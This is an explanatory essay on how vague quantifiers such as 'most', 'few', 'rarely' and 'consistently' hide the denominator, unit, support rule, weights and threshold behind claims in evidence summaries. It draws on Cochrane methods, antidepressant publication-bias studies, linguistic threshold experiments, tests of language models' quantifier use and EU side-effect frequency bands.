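# Stating the proportion behind "most", "rarely" and "consistently" in summaries of evidence

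## What "most studies find a benefit" leaves unstated

Deep research agents are language-model systems that search the web, read dozens or hundreds of sources and write a report with citations. A supervisor deciding whether to rely on the report can check a sentence that carries one citation, such as "the trial enrolled 344 women", by finding the passage on the cited page and comparing the two. Software can do much the same. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) pair each sentence of a report with each page it cites, fetch the page, and have a language model judge whether the page supports the sentence.

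A few lines later she reaches "most studies find a benefit", and there is no passage she can open to check it. The sentence may cite five studies that did find a benefit, but twenty others may have found none. One negative study wouldn't refute the claim either. She could only check it by counting, and the sentence gives no indication of what to count.

An aggregate claim describes how a whole body of sources divides, as "most studies find a benefit" does. Its quantifier is the word or phrase that tells the reader how many or how often ("most", "few", "rarely", "10 of 12"). Tests of citation quality tend not to cover such claims. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which a model is given one cited passage and has to prefer a claim that the passage warrants to a slightly stronger one that it does not. The test deliberately excludes aggregation across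 several sources, because that requires a judgement about a set of sources.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes two ways of checking a claim $C$. Checking it against a passage $d$ gives a verdict $f(C, d)$. Checking it against the literature gives a verdict $f(C, \mathcal{D})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of passages, and the person or model doing the checking has to decide which passages to include and how many are needed. The paper reports a test of the one-passage method on 406 claims about molecular interactions, with labels taken from the records of expert database curators. Given a single reference abstract chosen by an expert, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the label on 60.3% of the claims. With five abstracts from a search engine, agreement fell to 52.2%. Always answering "support"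 would have scored 54.7%, because 222 of the 406 claims carry that label. (The model could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss.) The claims had the form "CSK directly activates SRC", with no "most" in them, so the experiment bears on aggregate claims only indirectly, but supplying more passages did not give the model a way to combine them.

The supervisor will not find the missing count elsewhere in the report either. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), current research agents leave no record that would let a reader reconstruct how they weighed conflicting evidence. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models and found a consistent gap between the quality of the finished reports and how faithfully they aggregated their evidence.

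Human reviewers had the same habit long before. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) discuss it in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, chapter 12 of the Cochrane Handbook, a methods manual for systematic reviews of health research. They class phrases like "most studies found", "the majority of studies" and "few studies" as vote counting, which means summarising studies by how many fall on each side rather than by how large their effects are. Reviewers often do this informally, perhaps without noticing, and then rarely report how they did it, so a reader may be unable to tell whether they sorted the studies by a valid rule.

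### Five choices behind one proportion

The claim becomes checkable once somebody writes it out as a proportion. Let $D$ be the set of items under discussion. For each item $i$ in $D$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the item meets the rule for supporting the claim and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of the item. The claim is true when

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i \in D} w_i} > t$$

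where $t$ is the threshold. For "few" and "rarely" the inequality turns round, and $p$ has to lie below $t$. If all the weights are equal they cancel, and $p$ is a plain count, $u/n$: the number of supporting items over the number of items. That is the estimate McKenzie and Brennan give for the share of effects that favour a treatment.

Writing "most studies find a benefit" involves five choices, none of them peculiar to science. A building manager, for example, might report that "most residents want the new parking rule" after putting a slip through the door of all 20 flats and getting 12 back: seven yes, two "don't mind" and three no.

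The denominator, $D$, is the set of items from which she calculates the proportion. Seven of the 12 returned slips is 58%, but seven of the 20 flats is 35%. With a threshold of one half, her sentence is therefore true of the people who answered but not established for the whole building. A reviewer must likewise decide whether to count studies that never measured the outcome, or that measured it but reported it too vaguely to use.

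She also counted flats, and flats are only one possible unit of counting. If the nine flats that answered "yes" or "don't mind" house one adult each and the three that answered "no" house three each, then seven of 18 adults want the rule, or 39%. In research the usual trap is a trial with several publications. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, use the migraine drug erenumab as one of their cases: the primary report of a trial named STRIVE, a later analysis of STRIVE, and the report of a separate trial, ARISE. That makes three papers and two trials. (GPT-5.5 could pick out the separate trial when they asked it directly, yet it credited the second STRIVE paper as independent corroboration when it had to combine the evidence.)

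Whether the two residents who don't mind count as "wanting" the rule depends on the support rule, which decides when $s_i$ is 1. Including them raises the share of returned slips from 58% to 75%. For a trial, "found a benefit" might mean that the result favoured the treatment, that it was statistically significant, or that the investigators concluded in favour of the treatment. The same trial can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

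A plain count gives every vote equal weight, a choice that is easy to overlook. Some owners' associations weight votes by floor area instead. If the three flats that said no measure 150 square metres each and the other nine measure 60 each, the seven yes votes represent 420 of 990 square metres, or 42%. A reviewer might likewise want to give a trial of 2,000 patients more weight than a trial of 65, or give less weight to trials at high risk of bias, meaning trials whose design or conduct could have distorted the result.

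Finally, the phrase doesn't give the threshold for "most". At 58%, the manager can write "most" if the word means anything over half, but not if the house rules require two thirds.

The residents' votes were the same in all of these calculations. The manager could have made the calculations unnecessary by writing "of the 12 flats that returned a slip, one vote per flat, seven ticked yes". This replaces the vague quantifier with a count and specifies the denominator, the unit, the support rule and the weights, so anybody with the slips can check it. The residents can then decide whether seven of 12 is enough to change the parking rule.

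### Claims about the literature and claims about the world

Writers move without much thought from "most trials report that the drug beats placebo", which is a statement about trials, to "the drug beats placebo", which is a statement about patients. The phrase "most studies find a benefit" covers only the statement about trials.

Antidepressants show how much published trials can differ from the full set of trials conducted. Companies seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must register in advance all the trials they mean to rely on, so the agency's files include trials that were never published. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 antidepressant trials in those files with what appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable.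 Journals published all but one of the positive trials, but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were presented as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched primary and secondary ones.

Someone who reads only the journals therefore counts 62 positive trials out of 77 (81%), while someone who reads the files counts 53 out of 105 (50.5%). Both can correctly write "most trials found a benefit" if "most" means more than half. Journal readers would also have struggled to notice the discrepancy, because only four of the 77 published trials reported unambiguously that the drug had done no better than placebo.

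The count of 53 doesn't show that the drugs barely work. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged exactly half of them, 15, positive, so "most trials were positive" is false. Yet in the pooled FDA data the drugs did better than placebo, with a standardised mean difference (the gap between the groups, in units of the standard deviation of the scores) of 0.24 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.30. The difference based on the journal articles was 0.29.

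These findings are compatible because a trial counted as positive only if the drug was clearly and statistically superior on the main outcome, and many trials of a drug with a modest real effect will not meet that standard. The result covers the efficacy of four drugs, not their safety. It is not a fully independent check on the 2018 paper, because the two comparisons share 74 older trials. Even so, it shows that a drug can have a modest benefit without most trials finding it. Conversely, most published trials can report a benefit from a treatment that does nothing, if the trials that found no benefit stay unpublished.

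A verifier has to decide early whether a claim is about the literature or about the world. The first kind needs a count, with the choices behind it stated, while the second needs effect sizes, some account of bias, and a view on what is missing from the record. Counting directions of effect supplies none of the evidence needed for a claim about the world. As McKenzie and Brennan note, it gives no information on the size of the effect and doesn't account for the size of the studies. A generic, meaning a general statement with no quantifier, such as "antidepressants relieve depression", usually reads as a claim about the world even when the writer has only counted papers.

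### Fifteen trials of midwife-led care

The abstract of *Midwife‐led continuity models versus other models of care for childbearing women*, a Cochrane review with a search date of January 2016, states that "the majority of included studies" reported higher maternal satisfaction when a midwife was the lead professional from the first booking to the weeks after the birth. The review included 15 trials, but only ten reported satisfaction, so "the majority" could mean most of the 15 or most of the ten. If six or seven trials had favoured midwife-led care, the claim would be true of the ten but false of the 15.

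The reviewers had declined to pool the satisfaction results because the trials measured different things with different instruments at different times. McKenzie and Brennan warn that a reviewer who considers a synthesis inappropriate but then writes that the majority of studies showed improvement has carried out a synthesis anyway. The full text names the ten trials and tabulates many of their results, so a patient reader can attempt the count there, but not from the abstract alone. The set of trials also changes over time. A later update, *Midwife continuity of care models versus other models of care*, covers 17 studies and 18,533 women.

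The worked example in the Handbook chapter is more convenient than this review for working through the five choices. It has 15 randomised trials that compare midwife-led continuity of care with other models, and the outcome is satisfaction with care. McKenzie and Brennan based it loosely on the review but made up the data for teaching, so the numbers are not evidence about midwives. They are easy to mistake for real results because seven of the trial names belong to real trials in the 2016 review. The real review has an odds ratio of 4.22 for the item "encouraged to ask questions", while the invented trial with that item, Rowley 1995, has 1.02.

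The imaginary trials report 32 satisfaction outcomes, from one to 11 per trial. The reviewers choose one outcome from each trial by a rule fixed in advance. They prefer a global measure of satisfaction to a narrower one, and if two measures are equally relevant, they take the one with the best evidence of validity. The chapter then works through scenarios in which less and less information is available. In Scenario 4, which has the least, the reviewers know little more than the direction of each effect. For three trials they don't know even that, only that the result was not significant.

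The table gives the data for the selected outcomes. The odds ratio is the odds of being satisfied under midwife-led care divided by the odds under other care, so a value above 1 favours midwife-led care. In Biro 2000, 260 of 344 women were satisfied under midwife-led care and 192 of 287 under other care, so the odds ratio is (260/84) / (192/95) = 1.53. The two-sided P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the model of care had no effect on satisfaction.

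| Trial | Odds ratio | Two-sided P value | Risk of bias | Direction reported in Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry 2005 | 1.21 | not significant, no figure | Low | Yes |
| Frances 2000 | 0.90 | 0.606 | Low | Yes |
| Rowley 1995 | 1.02 | 0.685 | Low | No |
| Waldenstrom 2001 | 1.23 | 0.490 | Low | Yes |
| Zhang 2011 | 1.10 | 0.341 | Low | Yes |
| Biro 2000 | 1.53 | 0.018 | Some concerns | Yes |
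| Crowe 2010 | 1.3 | 0.135 | Some concerns | No |
| Finn 1997 | 1.4 | 0.061 | Some concerns | Yes |
| Harvey 1996 | 0.8 | 0.368 | Some concerns | Yes |
| Johns 2004 | 1.38 | below 0.001 | Some concerns | Yes |
| Parr 2002 | 0.85 | 0.685 | Some concerns | No |
| Flint 1989 | 1.58 | 0.059 | High | Yes |
| Kidman 2007 | 1.5 | 0.035 | High | Yes |
| Mac Vicar 1993 | 1.80 | below 0.001 | High | Yes |
| Turnbull 1996 | 2.3 | 0.072 | High | Yes |

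The chapter's tables disagree in places. One earlier table lists Zhang 2011 under "some concerns", and another gives Rowley 1995 a P value of 0.930. The values here come from the table used for the chapter's syntheses.

Most readers of "most studies find a benefit" never see all the results behind it. Even with all 15 rows available, a reader checking the sentence still has to make the five choices, and the share of trials "finding a benefit" ranges from about a quarter to over four fifths depending on how she makes them.

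## The threshold: what proportion "most", "many" and "few" convey

A reader who has settled the other four choices and arrived at a proportion still has to decide whether it is large enough for "most". The antidepressant trials in the FDA's files are an especially awkward case, because the agency judged 53 of the 105 positive, or 50.5%. "Most of the trials were positive" is true by the textbook definition, but plenty of people would object to it.

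That definition makes "most A are B" true when the As that are B outnumber the As that are not:

$$|A \cap B| > |A \setminus B|$$

The bars stand for the number of members in a set. If A is the set of trials and B the set of things the FDA judged positive, the left side is 53 and the right side is 52. For any finite set, this means that more than half of the As are B, so the threshold is one half, and "most" and "more than half" are true in exactly the same situations.

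The linguist Martin Hackl (2009) kept that condition but derived it differently. He analysed "most" as the superlative of "many", just as "tallest" is the superlative of "tall". A superlative makes a comparison, here between the As that are B and the As that are not. On his view, as Denić and Szymanik describe it in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, someone checking "most" only has to compare those two groups, while someone checking "more than half" has to work out the total and halve it.

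### Why "most" sounds wrong at 51%

Stephanie Solt, another linguist, pointed out that in 2008 women and girls made up 50.7% of the American population. "More than half of Americans are female" is an acceptable way to report this, but "most Americans are female" sounds wrong. She also found that writers hardly ever used "most" for proportions between 50% and 55%. Their use of the word rose steadily above that range and peaked at 80–85%.

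Solt keeps the textbook threshold of one half and proposes that people compare the two groups roughly, as they would judge two piles by eye. They therefore tend to say "most" only when the difference is plain, and readers come to expect that. Others also keep the threshold at one half but blame vagueness, saying that people are less sure whether "most" applies just above the line. Denić and Szymanik think the textbook definition is wrong. On their account, the context supplies a threshold $r$, anywhere from 0.5 up to (but not including) 1, and "most" is true when the proportion exceeds $r$.

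This disagreement affects how a verifier judges the claim "most of the trials were positive" when 50.5% of them were. If Solt is right, the claim is true but misleading, whereas if Denić and Szymanik are right, it may be false.

They used negation to test whether "well over half" is part of the meaning of "most" or an inference that readers add, because added inferences usually disappear when the sentence is negated. For example, "Tom had tea or coffee" suggests that he did not have both, but nobody takes "Tom didn't have tea or coffee" to be true if he had both. So if "well over half" is only an added inference, it should disappear from "it is not the case that most…", and the thresholds for "most" and "more than half" should then be the same.

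In the first experiment, 165 people read a statement such as "60% of the birlers are enciad" and judged whether a sentence such as "Most of the birlers are enciad" was true or false. The words were invented so that readers would have no expectations about them. The average threshold for "most" was 51.7% in the plain sentence and 51.0% in the negated one, compared with 48.4% and 47.3% for "more than half". No statement used a percentage between 46% and 52%, so a threshold of exactly 50% would be recorded as 49%. A second experiment, with 235 people, used "each boy" and "no boy" in place of plain and negated sentences. The thresholds were 55.9% and 54.8% for "most", and 48.7% and 48.6% for "more than half".

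The gap remained under negation in both experiments, which is evidence against the added inference. But one of two statistical tests in the second experiment did find that the kind of sentence affected the gap. The gap is also small. Denić and Szymanik cite an earlier experiment by Ramotowska and colleagues (2020) that put the average thresholds at 50% for "more than half" and 53% for "most".

Individual thresholds for "most" vary around the 53% average. In the two experiments, their standard deviation was between 7 and 14 points, while for "more than half" it was never above 4.4. A separate analysis of 71 people grouped them by their thresholds. The average for "most" was 50.5% in the largest group, which had 30 people, and 62% in a group of ten. "Most" also has an upper limit, at least in conversation. Mira Ariel found in 2003 that people readily accept "most" at 99% but not at 100%.

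### Threshold, vagueness and slips

Someone who answers "false" at 53% may have a high threshold, be unsure because 53% is close to their threshold, or have pressed the wrong key. To separate these possibilities, the analysis of the 71 people estimated each person's threshold for each of five quantifiers, how vague that threshold was, and how often the person answered by mistake (response noise). Every participant judged 50 sentences per quantifier against stated percentages. "More than half" was less vague than "most", and "most" was less vague than "many". People made more mistakes with "few" and "fewer than half" than with "many" and "more than half".

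In *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (2026), Sarafoglou, Giacobello, Godmann and colleagues revise this model. Let $c$ be the proportion a person sees, $\beta$ her threshold, $\alpha$ her vagueness and $\gamma$ her response noise. Below the threshold she answers "true" only by mistake, with probability $\gamma$. From the threshold upwards,

$$P(\text{true}) = \gamma + (1 - 2\gamma)\left(1 - e^{-(c-\beta)/\alpha}\right)$$

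so her chance of answering "true" climbs from $\gamma$ towards $1-\gamma$, steeply if $\alpha$ is small and gently if it is large.

When people read the proportion as a percentage, the group estimates for "most" were a threshold of 0.51, vagueness of about 0.023 and noise of 0.02. With those values, the formula gives a 36% chance of a "true" response when the proportion is 52%, 81% when it is 55% and 96% when it is 60%. For "more than half", with a threshold of 0.50 and vagueness of about 0.004, the chance is 97% when the proportion is 52%.

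This seems to support the view that the two expressions share a threshold and differ in vagueness, though a direct test of whether "most" had both a higher threshold and more noise was inconclusive. But the result depends partly on the model, which by design puts all the vagueness above the threshold. If the threshold is instead defined as the point at which half the answers are "true", the same data give 53% for "most". Ramotowska and colleagues (2023) had used yet another model and put the threshold for "most" at about 65%, but when Sarafoglou and colleagues reanalysed the same data in their first study, they got 50% to 51%. A figure such as 53% therefore means little without the definition of the threshold.

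That first study also tested whether people stick to their thresholds. Sixty-three people did the task twice, about two weeks apart, and the data provided overwhelming evidence for a model whose parameters could change over one whose parameters stayed exactly the same. The fixed model excluded even tiny changes, though. The group threshold for "most" moved by one point, and individual thresholds in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.92. The main analysis also found that each person kept her quantifiers in the same order, but this conclusion reversed when the researchers made narrower starting assumptions about the parameters.

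Changing the task affected people's judgements far more than waiting two weeks did. In the second study, 178 people judged the quantifiers once against written percentages and once against pictures of 432 dots in two colours.

| Quantifier | Threshold, percentages | Half answer "true", percentages | Threshold, pictures | Half answer "true", pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50% | 50% | 39% | 46% |
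| Most | 51% | 53% | 42% | 49% |
| Many | 40% | 43% | 26% | 32% |
| Fewer than half | 50% | 50% | 48% | 44% |
| Few | 56% | 41% | 57% | 37% |

For "few" and "fewer than half", the threshold is the point below which people start to answer "true". Presumably nobody believes that 46% is more than half, so much of the shift seen with the pictures must come from people misjudging the dots. The sessions were also a week apart, so any effect of the delay cannot be separated from the effect of changing the task.

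When told that 41% of the dots were green, people were as likely as not to agree that few of them were. Most writers would intend a much lower proportion by "few trials reported harm". The estimated threshold again depends on the model used. Ramotowska and colleagues' 2023 analysis had put the threshold for "few" at around 23%.

### "Many" and "few" depend on what people expected

"Most" at least has a textbook threshold to argue about. "Many" has none, and it is ambiguous as well. The linguist Barbara Partee (1989) distinguished two readings, which Schöller and Franke, in *How many manys?*, write as

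$$|A \cap B| \geq x_{\min} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \geq k_{\min}$$

The left-hand formula gives the count reading, and the right-hand formula gives the proportion reading. For "few", the inequality signs are reversed and the limits become maximums. If 40 of 400 trials report headaches, "many trials report headaches" can be true as a count, because 40 trials is a lot, but false as a proportion, because 10% is a small share. "Many of the trials" suggests the proportion reading, but summaries often leave out "of the".

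Neither formula fixes the limit. Schöller and Franke gave 160 people short stories and asked them to guess a number. In one story, Ed has nine or 12 muffins and eats "many muffins". Some participants read that he was hungry, others that he was full. Across 16 such stories, people on average took "many" to mean 73% of the total when the story led them to expect a high number, and 58% when it led them to expect a low one. With "many of the", which has the proportion reading, the averages also differed, at 67% and 58%.

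An older theory, by Clark and by Fernando and Kamp, turns this dependence into a rule. Let $P$ be what a person expects before she hears the number. The smallest number that counts as "many" is then

$$x_{\min} = \min\{n : P(|A \cap B| \leq n) > \theta\}$$

where $\theta$ is a cut-off that stays the same from one situation to the next. In words, a number is "many" if it is high enough in the range of what she expected. When Schöller and Franke fitted a single cut-off to the proportional stories, they got 0.83.

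Two readers can correctly call the same 30% "many" and "few" if they expected different proportions. Suppose that six of 20 trials of a new drug report liver damage. One reader expected each trial to have a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, so she expected about four such trials. Her probability of seeing five or fewer was 0.80, and of six or fewer 0.91. Six is the first number to pass the 0.83 threshold for "many", so she would call six trials "many". A second reader knows that a related drug is hard on the liver and expected a 60% chance per trial. For him, "many" starts at 14 trials, and the probability of seeing six or fewer was under 1%, so he would call six trials "few".

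The numbers in this example are invented, and the cut-off of 0.83 does not fit every case. A model with a separate cut-off for each story fitted the data better, and the plausible range for the cut-off included 0.83 in only 12 of 20 story versions. For the count reading, the best single value was 0.69. The muffin experiment does establish that expectations change the number a word conveys. This can cause trouble in a summary, because a writer who has just read 200 papers on a subject has different expectations from a reader who is still learning about it.

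People disagree about these words even when no story is involved. Ten of the 71 people in the analysis described earlier were in a group that left a gap between "few" and "many", counting some proportions as neither. Another six accepted some proportions as both.

### How language models use the words

Researchers have also used these methods to test language models. In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models and 400 people a total between 10 and 1,000 and a part of it, such as 500 balls of which 234 were yellow, and asked whether "many" were yellow. They later excluded 38 of the people for failing attention checks. The models are now old (GPT-4o was the newest from OpenAI), so the results are mainly of historical interest.

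The paper's main finding is that models came closer to human thresholds on exact quantifiers ("more than half", "less than half") than on vague ones ("many", "few"). Its table of averages supports this for the GPT models, which were 7 points from the human threshold on "more than half" and 16 on "many". But in the same table, the open-weight models have larger gaps on the exact quantifiers than on the vague ones, so the finding is weaker than it sounds.

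Zhang and colleagues also found that people's threshold for "many" stayed at roughly the same proportion as the total grew, but in many of the models it fell. They suggest that the models may have been applying something like the count reading, even though the question stated the total. A model that did this while summarising could call 60 of 300 studies "many" but not six of 30, although both are 20%.

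Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, tested the count reading largely on its own. They collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who looked at photographs and used a slider to rate sentences such as "There are many horses in the image". Each photograph showed between two and 100 of the objects named, and the sentences mentioned no total from which to work out a proportion. The number of objects had the strongest effect on people's ratings. Of five models that handle both images and text, two followed the human pattern to some extent. The better of them, LLaVA-OneVision, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.52 for "many" and 0.30 for "few". Another model, Molmo, had a negative correlation for "many".

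The models' similarity to human judgements also depended on the prompt. It appeared when the researchers measured how probable each sentence was as a reply to a question about the quantity of objects, but disappeared when they asked for a description of the image instead. Wong and colleagues also found that the models behaved inconsistently when tested in different ways, so a model that rates "many" sensibly will not necessarily use it sensibly when writing. They did not test "most".

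*Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) tested 240 people in six languages, as well as five models. Each picture contained 100 shapes, some black squares and the rest white circles. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" (or the equivalents in their language) to describe the squares, and separately reported roughly what percentage of the shapes were squares. The second answer lets the researchers compare the word with the percentage the participant believed she saw.

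People used "most" more often for reported proportions of 91–100% than for any other band. The instruction-tuned models, which were trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length first, used it mainly for 51–60%. For the two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, the most common band was between 51% and 70%, depending on the language. GPT-4o used "most" across nearly the whole scale, and half of its uses fell between 40% and 70%, so some uses were false even by the textbook definition.

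There are reasons to be cautious about this contrast. The list of options had no "all" or "nearly all", so a person looking at 95 squares and five circles had no better word than "most". That probably pushed the human figure up, and Solt's peak of 80–85% in ordinary writing may be the better guide. The instruction-tuned models tended to underestimate the number of squares when there were more than 50. If a model seldom reports anything above 60%, its uses of "most" will cluster just below that. The reasoning models estimated the proportions accurately and still used "most" mainly for modest majorities, so their results are stronger evidence for the contrast. But in four of the six languages, including English, they did not differ significantly from people in how their choice of "most" changed with the reported proportion.

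### When writer and reader differ

It is unknown how far the thresholds measured in these experiments apply to a sentence like "most trials found a benefit". The participants judged balls, dots, squares and birlers, not studies. They were usually shown the proportion, whereas the reader of a research summary sees only the word and must guess the proportion. Nothing depended on the participants' answers, but the reader has expectations about the treatment and perhaps a decision to make.

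In the experiments, the lowest proportion at which many people accept "most" is somewhere in the low fifties, but people normally use the word for far higher proportions, around 80% or more. A reader who sees only the word has good reason to guess that the proportion is in that higher range.

Suppose 11 of 20 trials found a benefit and a research agent writes "most trials found a benefit", as the models in the squares experiment might have done. A verifier counts the trials and passes the sentence because 55% is above its threshold of one half. The reader pictures 16 or 17 trials out of 20, so she overestimates the number of favourable trials by five or six, even though everybody has followed a defensible rule.

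"Few" can also mislead, by making a proportion seem smaller than it is. If eight of 20 trials reported a serious side effect, the results for written percentages suggest that people would accept "few trials reported it" around half the time, since 40% is close to the point where judgements were evenly split. A patient reading this may well imagine two or three trials.

Verifiers can also disagree about "most". If it describes 11 of 20 trials (55%), a verifier with a threshold of 50% will accept it and one with a threshold of 62% will reject it. Both thresholds are within the range that the experiments found in ordinary adults, and recounting the trials won't resolve the disagreement. Both verifiers would accept "most" for 17 of 20.

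## Frequency and agreement words: "rarely", "often" and "consistently"

In "most trials found a benefit", the noun after "most" at least shows that the writer counted trials. "The drug rarely causes liver damage" has no such noun, so it could mean that few patients suffer liver damage, that few doses cause it, or that few cases appear in a year. "Often" is ambiguous in the same way. Each reading has its own denominator, the set of occasions on which the event could have happened, so the proportion can differ greatly between readings.

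In a hypothetical set of 20 drug trials with 1,000 patients each, 15 patients across 12 of the trials suffer liver damage. It would be fair to write that "trials often reported liver damage", because 12 of the 20 did (60%), and also that "liver damage occurred rarely", because it affected 15 of 20,000 patients (0.075%). A research agent that checks whether each paper mentions liver damage is counting trials. If it then writes that the drug "often causes liver damage", readers will take this as a claim about patients, and the 60% behind "often" is 800 times the rate among patients.

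### Rare per prompt, common per user

An event that is rare on any one occasion can be common among people who face many occasions. Say a chatbot makes up a source in reply to 1 in 10,000 prompts, and a regular user sends 5,000 prompts a year, or about 14 a day. Let $q$ be the chance per prompt and $n$ the number of prompts. If every prompt carries the same chance, independently of the others, the user's chance of getting at least one made-up source in a year is

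$$1-(1-q)^n = 1-0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.39$$

"The chatbot rarely makes up a source" is true of individual prompts, but 39% of regular users will get a made-up source within a year and 63% within two years. A million such users would get about 500,000 made-up sources a year.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here because real failures tend to cluster. The chatbot might make up sources only about one obscure subject, which only one user in 100 ever asks about. The rate over all prompts could still be 1 in 10,000, but that user would get about 50 made-up sources a year and the other 99 would get none, so 1% of users would be affected instead of 39%. Converting a rate per prompt into a rate per user requires knowing how the failures are spread across users, so a writer who has only the first figure should report it as "per prompt" and not state a share of users.

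### The European scale for side effects

Drug regulators dealt with this problem by giving each frequency word a numerical range. Companies that want to sell a medicine in the European Union have to supply a reference document for health professionals, the summary of product characteristics. The European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics (SmPC)* (2009) sets these bands for side effects:

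| Word | Share of patients | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | at least 1 in 10 | 10% or more |
| Common | at least 1 in 100, under 1 in 10 | 1% to under 10% |
| Uncommon | at least 1 in 1,000, under 1 in 100 | 0.1% to under 1% |
| Rare | at least 1 in 10,000, under 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| Very rare | under 1 in 10,000 | under 0.01% |

In *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, the Croatian medicines agency (HALMED) traces the bands to an international working group, CIOMS III. On this scale, the chatbot's failure is only just "rare" when counted per prompt, but "very common" when counted per regular user per year.

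In the European Commission's model wording, serious liver injury "may occur rarely (less than 1 case per 1,000 patients)". The Commission also tells companies not to write that a drug is "well tolerated" or that "adverse reactions are normally rare".

The share of patients affected still has to be measured over a set period, since more patients will have had a reaction after a year than after a week. Companies normally have to use the most representative period of exposure, and the Commission's examples are one week, three months and one year. The choice of period can change which frequency word applies. If a reaction occurs at a steady rate of once in every 500 patient-years of treatment, it affects 0.2% of patients over a year ("uncommon"), 0.05% over three months ("rare") and 0.004% over a week ("very rare").

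Some other rules lead to words for higher frequencies. Companies have to use the crude rate among patients on the drug, without subtracting the rate on placebo. If 6% of patients on the drug and 5% of those on placebo get headaches, headache is "common", although the drug accounts for only about one patient in 100. When different data sources point to different bands, the company normally picks the highest. If doctors report a new reaction after the drug goes on sale, the Commission calls it "rare" even if none of 3,600 people in suitable studies had it, because the data are still compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 1,200.

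### What lay readers take the words to mean

Defining a word in an official guideline doesn't change what patients understand by it. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet about a drug. Some leaflets gave the frequency of side effects in the European guideline's words and others in numbers. The readers then estimated how likely the side effects were.

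Those who had read the words gave higher estimates, by an average of 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". For "rare", the gap alone is about 100 times the upper limit of the official range.

People who had read the numbers also overestimated, but by less. In the trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% of them gave the figure they had just read. So some of the error doesn't come from the choice of words.

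*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports average estimates from an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Patients who saw the word "common" put it at 34.2%, compared with 8.1% for patients who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. This experiment is probably one of the ten that Büchter and colleagues pooled, so it illustrates their result without adding to the evidence for it. All ten trials came from two British research groups, and in nine of them participants were only asked to imagine taking the drug.

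Choosing a different word doesn't seem to solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues also mention a study in general practice that asked patients to assign percentages to frequency terms. The two lowest were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. A patient who takes "rarely" to mean 7.5% and reads the Commission's model sentence about liver injury will picture 75 cases per 1,000 patients instead of fewer than one.

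*Risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in the opposite direction, where participants saw a frequency and picked one of the five European words for it. Only 24% called 1 in 4,000 "rare", while 34% chose "uncommon". For 1 in 200, 29% chose the official word, "uncommon", and 45% chose "common". These answers don't fit the idea that the public simply attaches a bigger number to each word than regulators do. If "rare" meant something like 18% to these participants, 1 in 4,000 should have struck them as very rare. Perhaps any stated chance of harm feels large, whether it is given as a word or a number. The participants also had only five words to choose from, which may have led them to spread their answers out.

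It is less clear how much the overestimates matter. In the pooled trials, people who saw numbers said they were more likely to take the drug, by 1.45 points on a six-point scale for very common side effects and 0.39 points for rare ones. But *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations*, a national survey in England, found that people's estimates for the official words had little or no association with whether they expected side effects themselves.

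The main danger in a summary of evidence is copying a frequency word without its definition. A European product summary defines "rare" close to where the word appears, but a research agent that writes in its own report that a drug "rarely causes liver injury" omits the definition. A verifier that compares the two texts will find the same word in both and pass the sentence. Printing the number beside the word is the obvious fix, but it may not fully solve the problem. In the single trial that compared numbers alone with numbers plus words, adding the words seemed to weaken the effect of the numbers on how likely people thought the side effects were. Büchter and colleagues advise caution about that comparison, which they had not planned in advance.

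### Three meanings of "consistently"

"Trials consistently found that the treatment reduced pain" could describe at least three kinds of agreement between studies: every trial found a reduction, a large share of the trials did, or the reductions were about the same size.

The invented results below are changes on a 100-point pain scale from five large trials of each treatment. A positive number means less pain than in the comparison group.

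| Treatment | Results of the five trials | Every trial favours it? | Share in favour | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 12, 25, 40 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 38 points |
| B | 9, 10, 10, 11, −10 | No | 4 of 5 | 21 points |
| C | 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | No | 3 of 5 | 2 points |

Every trial of treatment A found that it reduced pain, but a patient who reads that it "consistently" reduces pain can't tell whether to expect a reduction of 2 points or 40. Four trials of treatment B agree closely and a fifth found harm, so a writer who calls these results consistent is telling the reader not to worry about the fifth. Treatment C has the most similar results of the three, because each of its trials found almost no effect.

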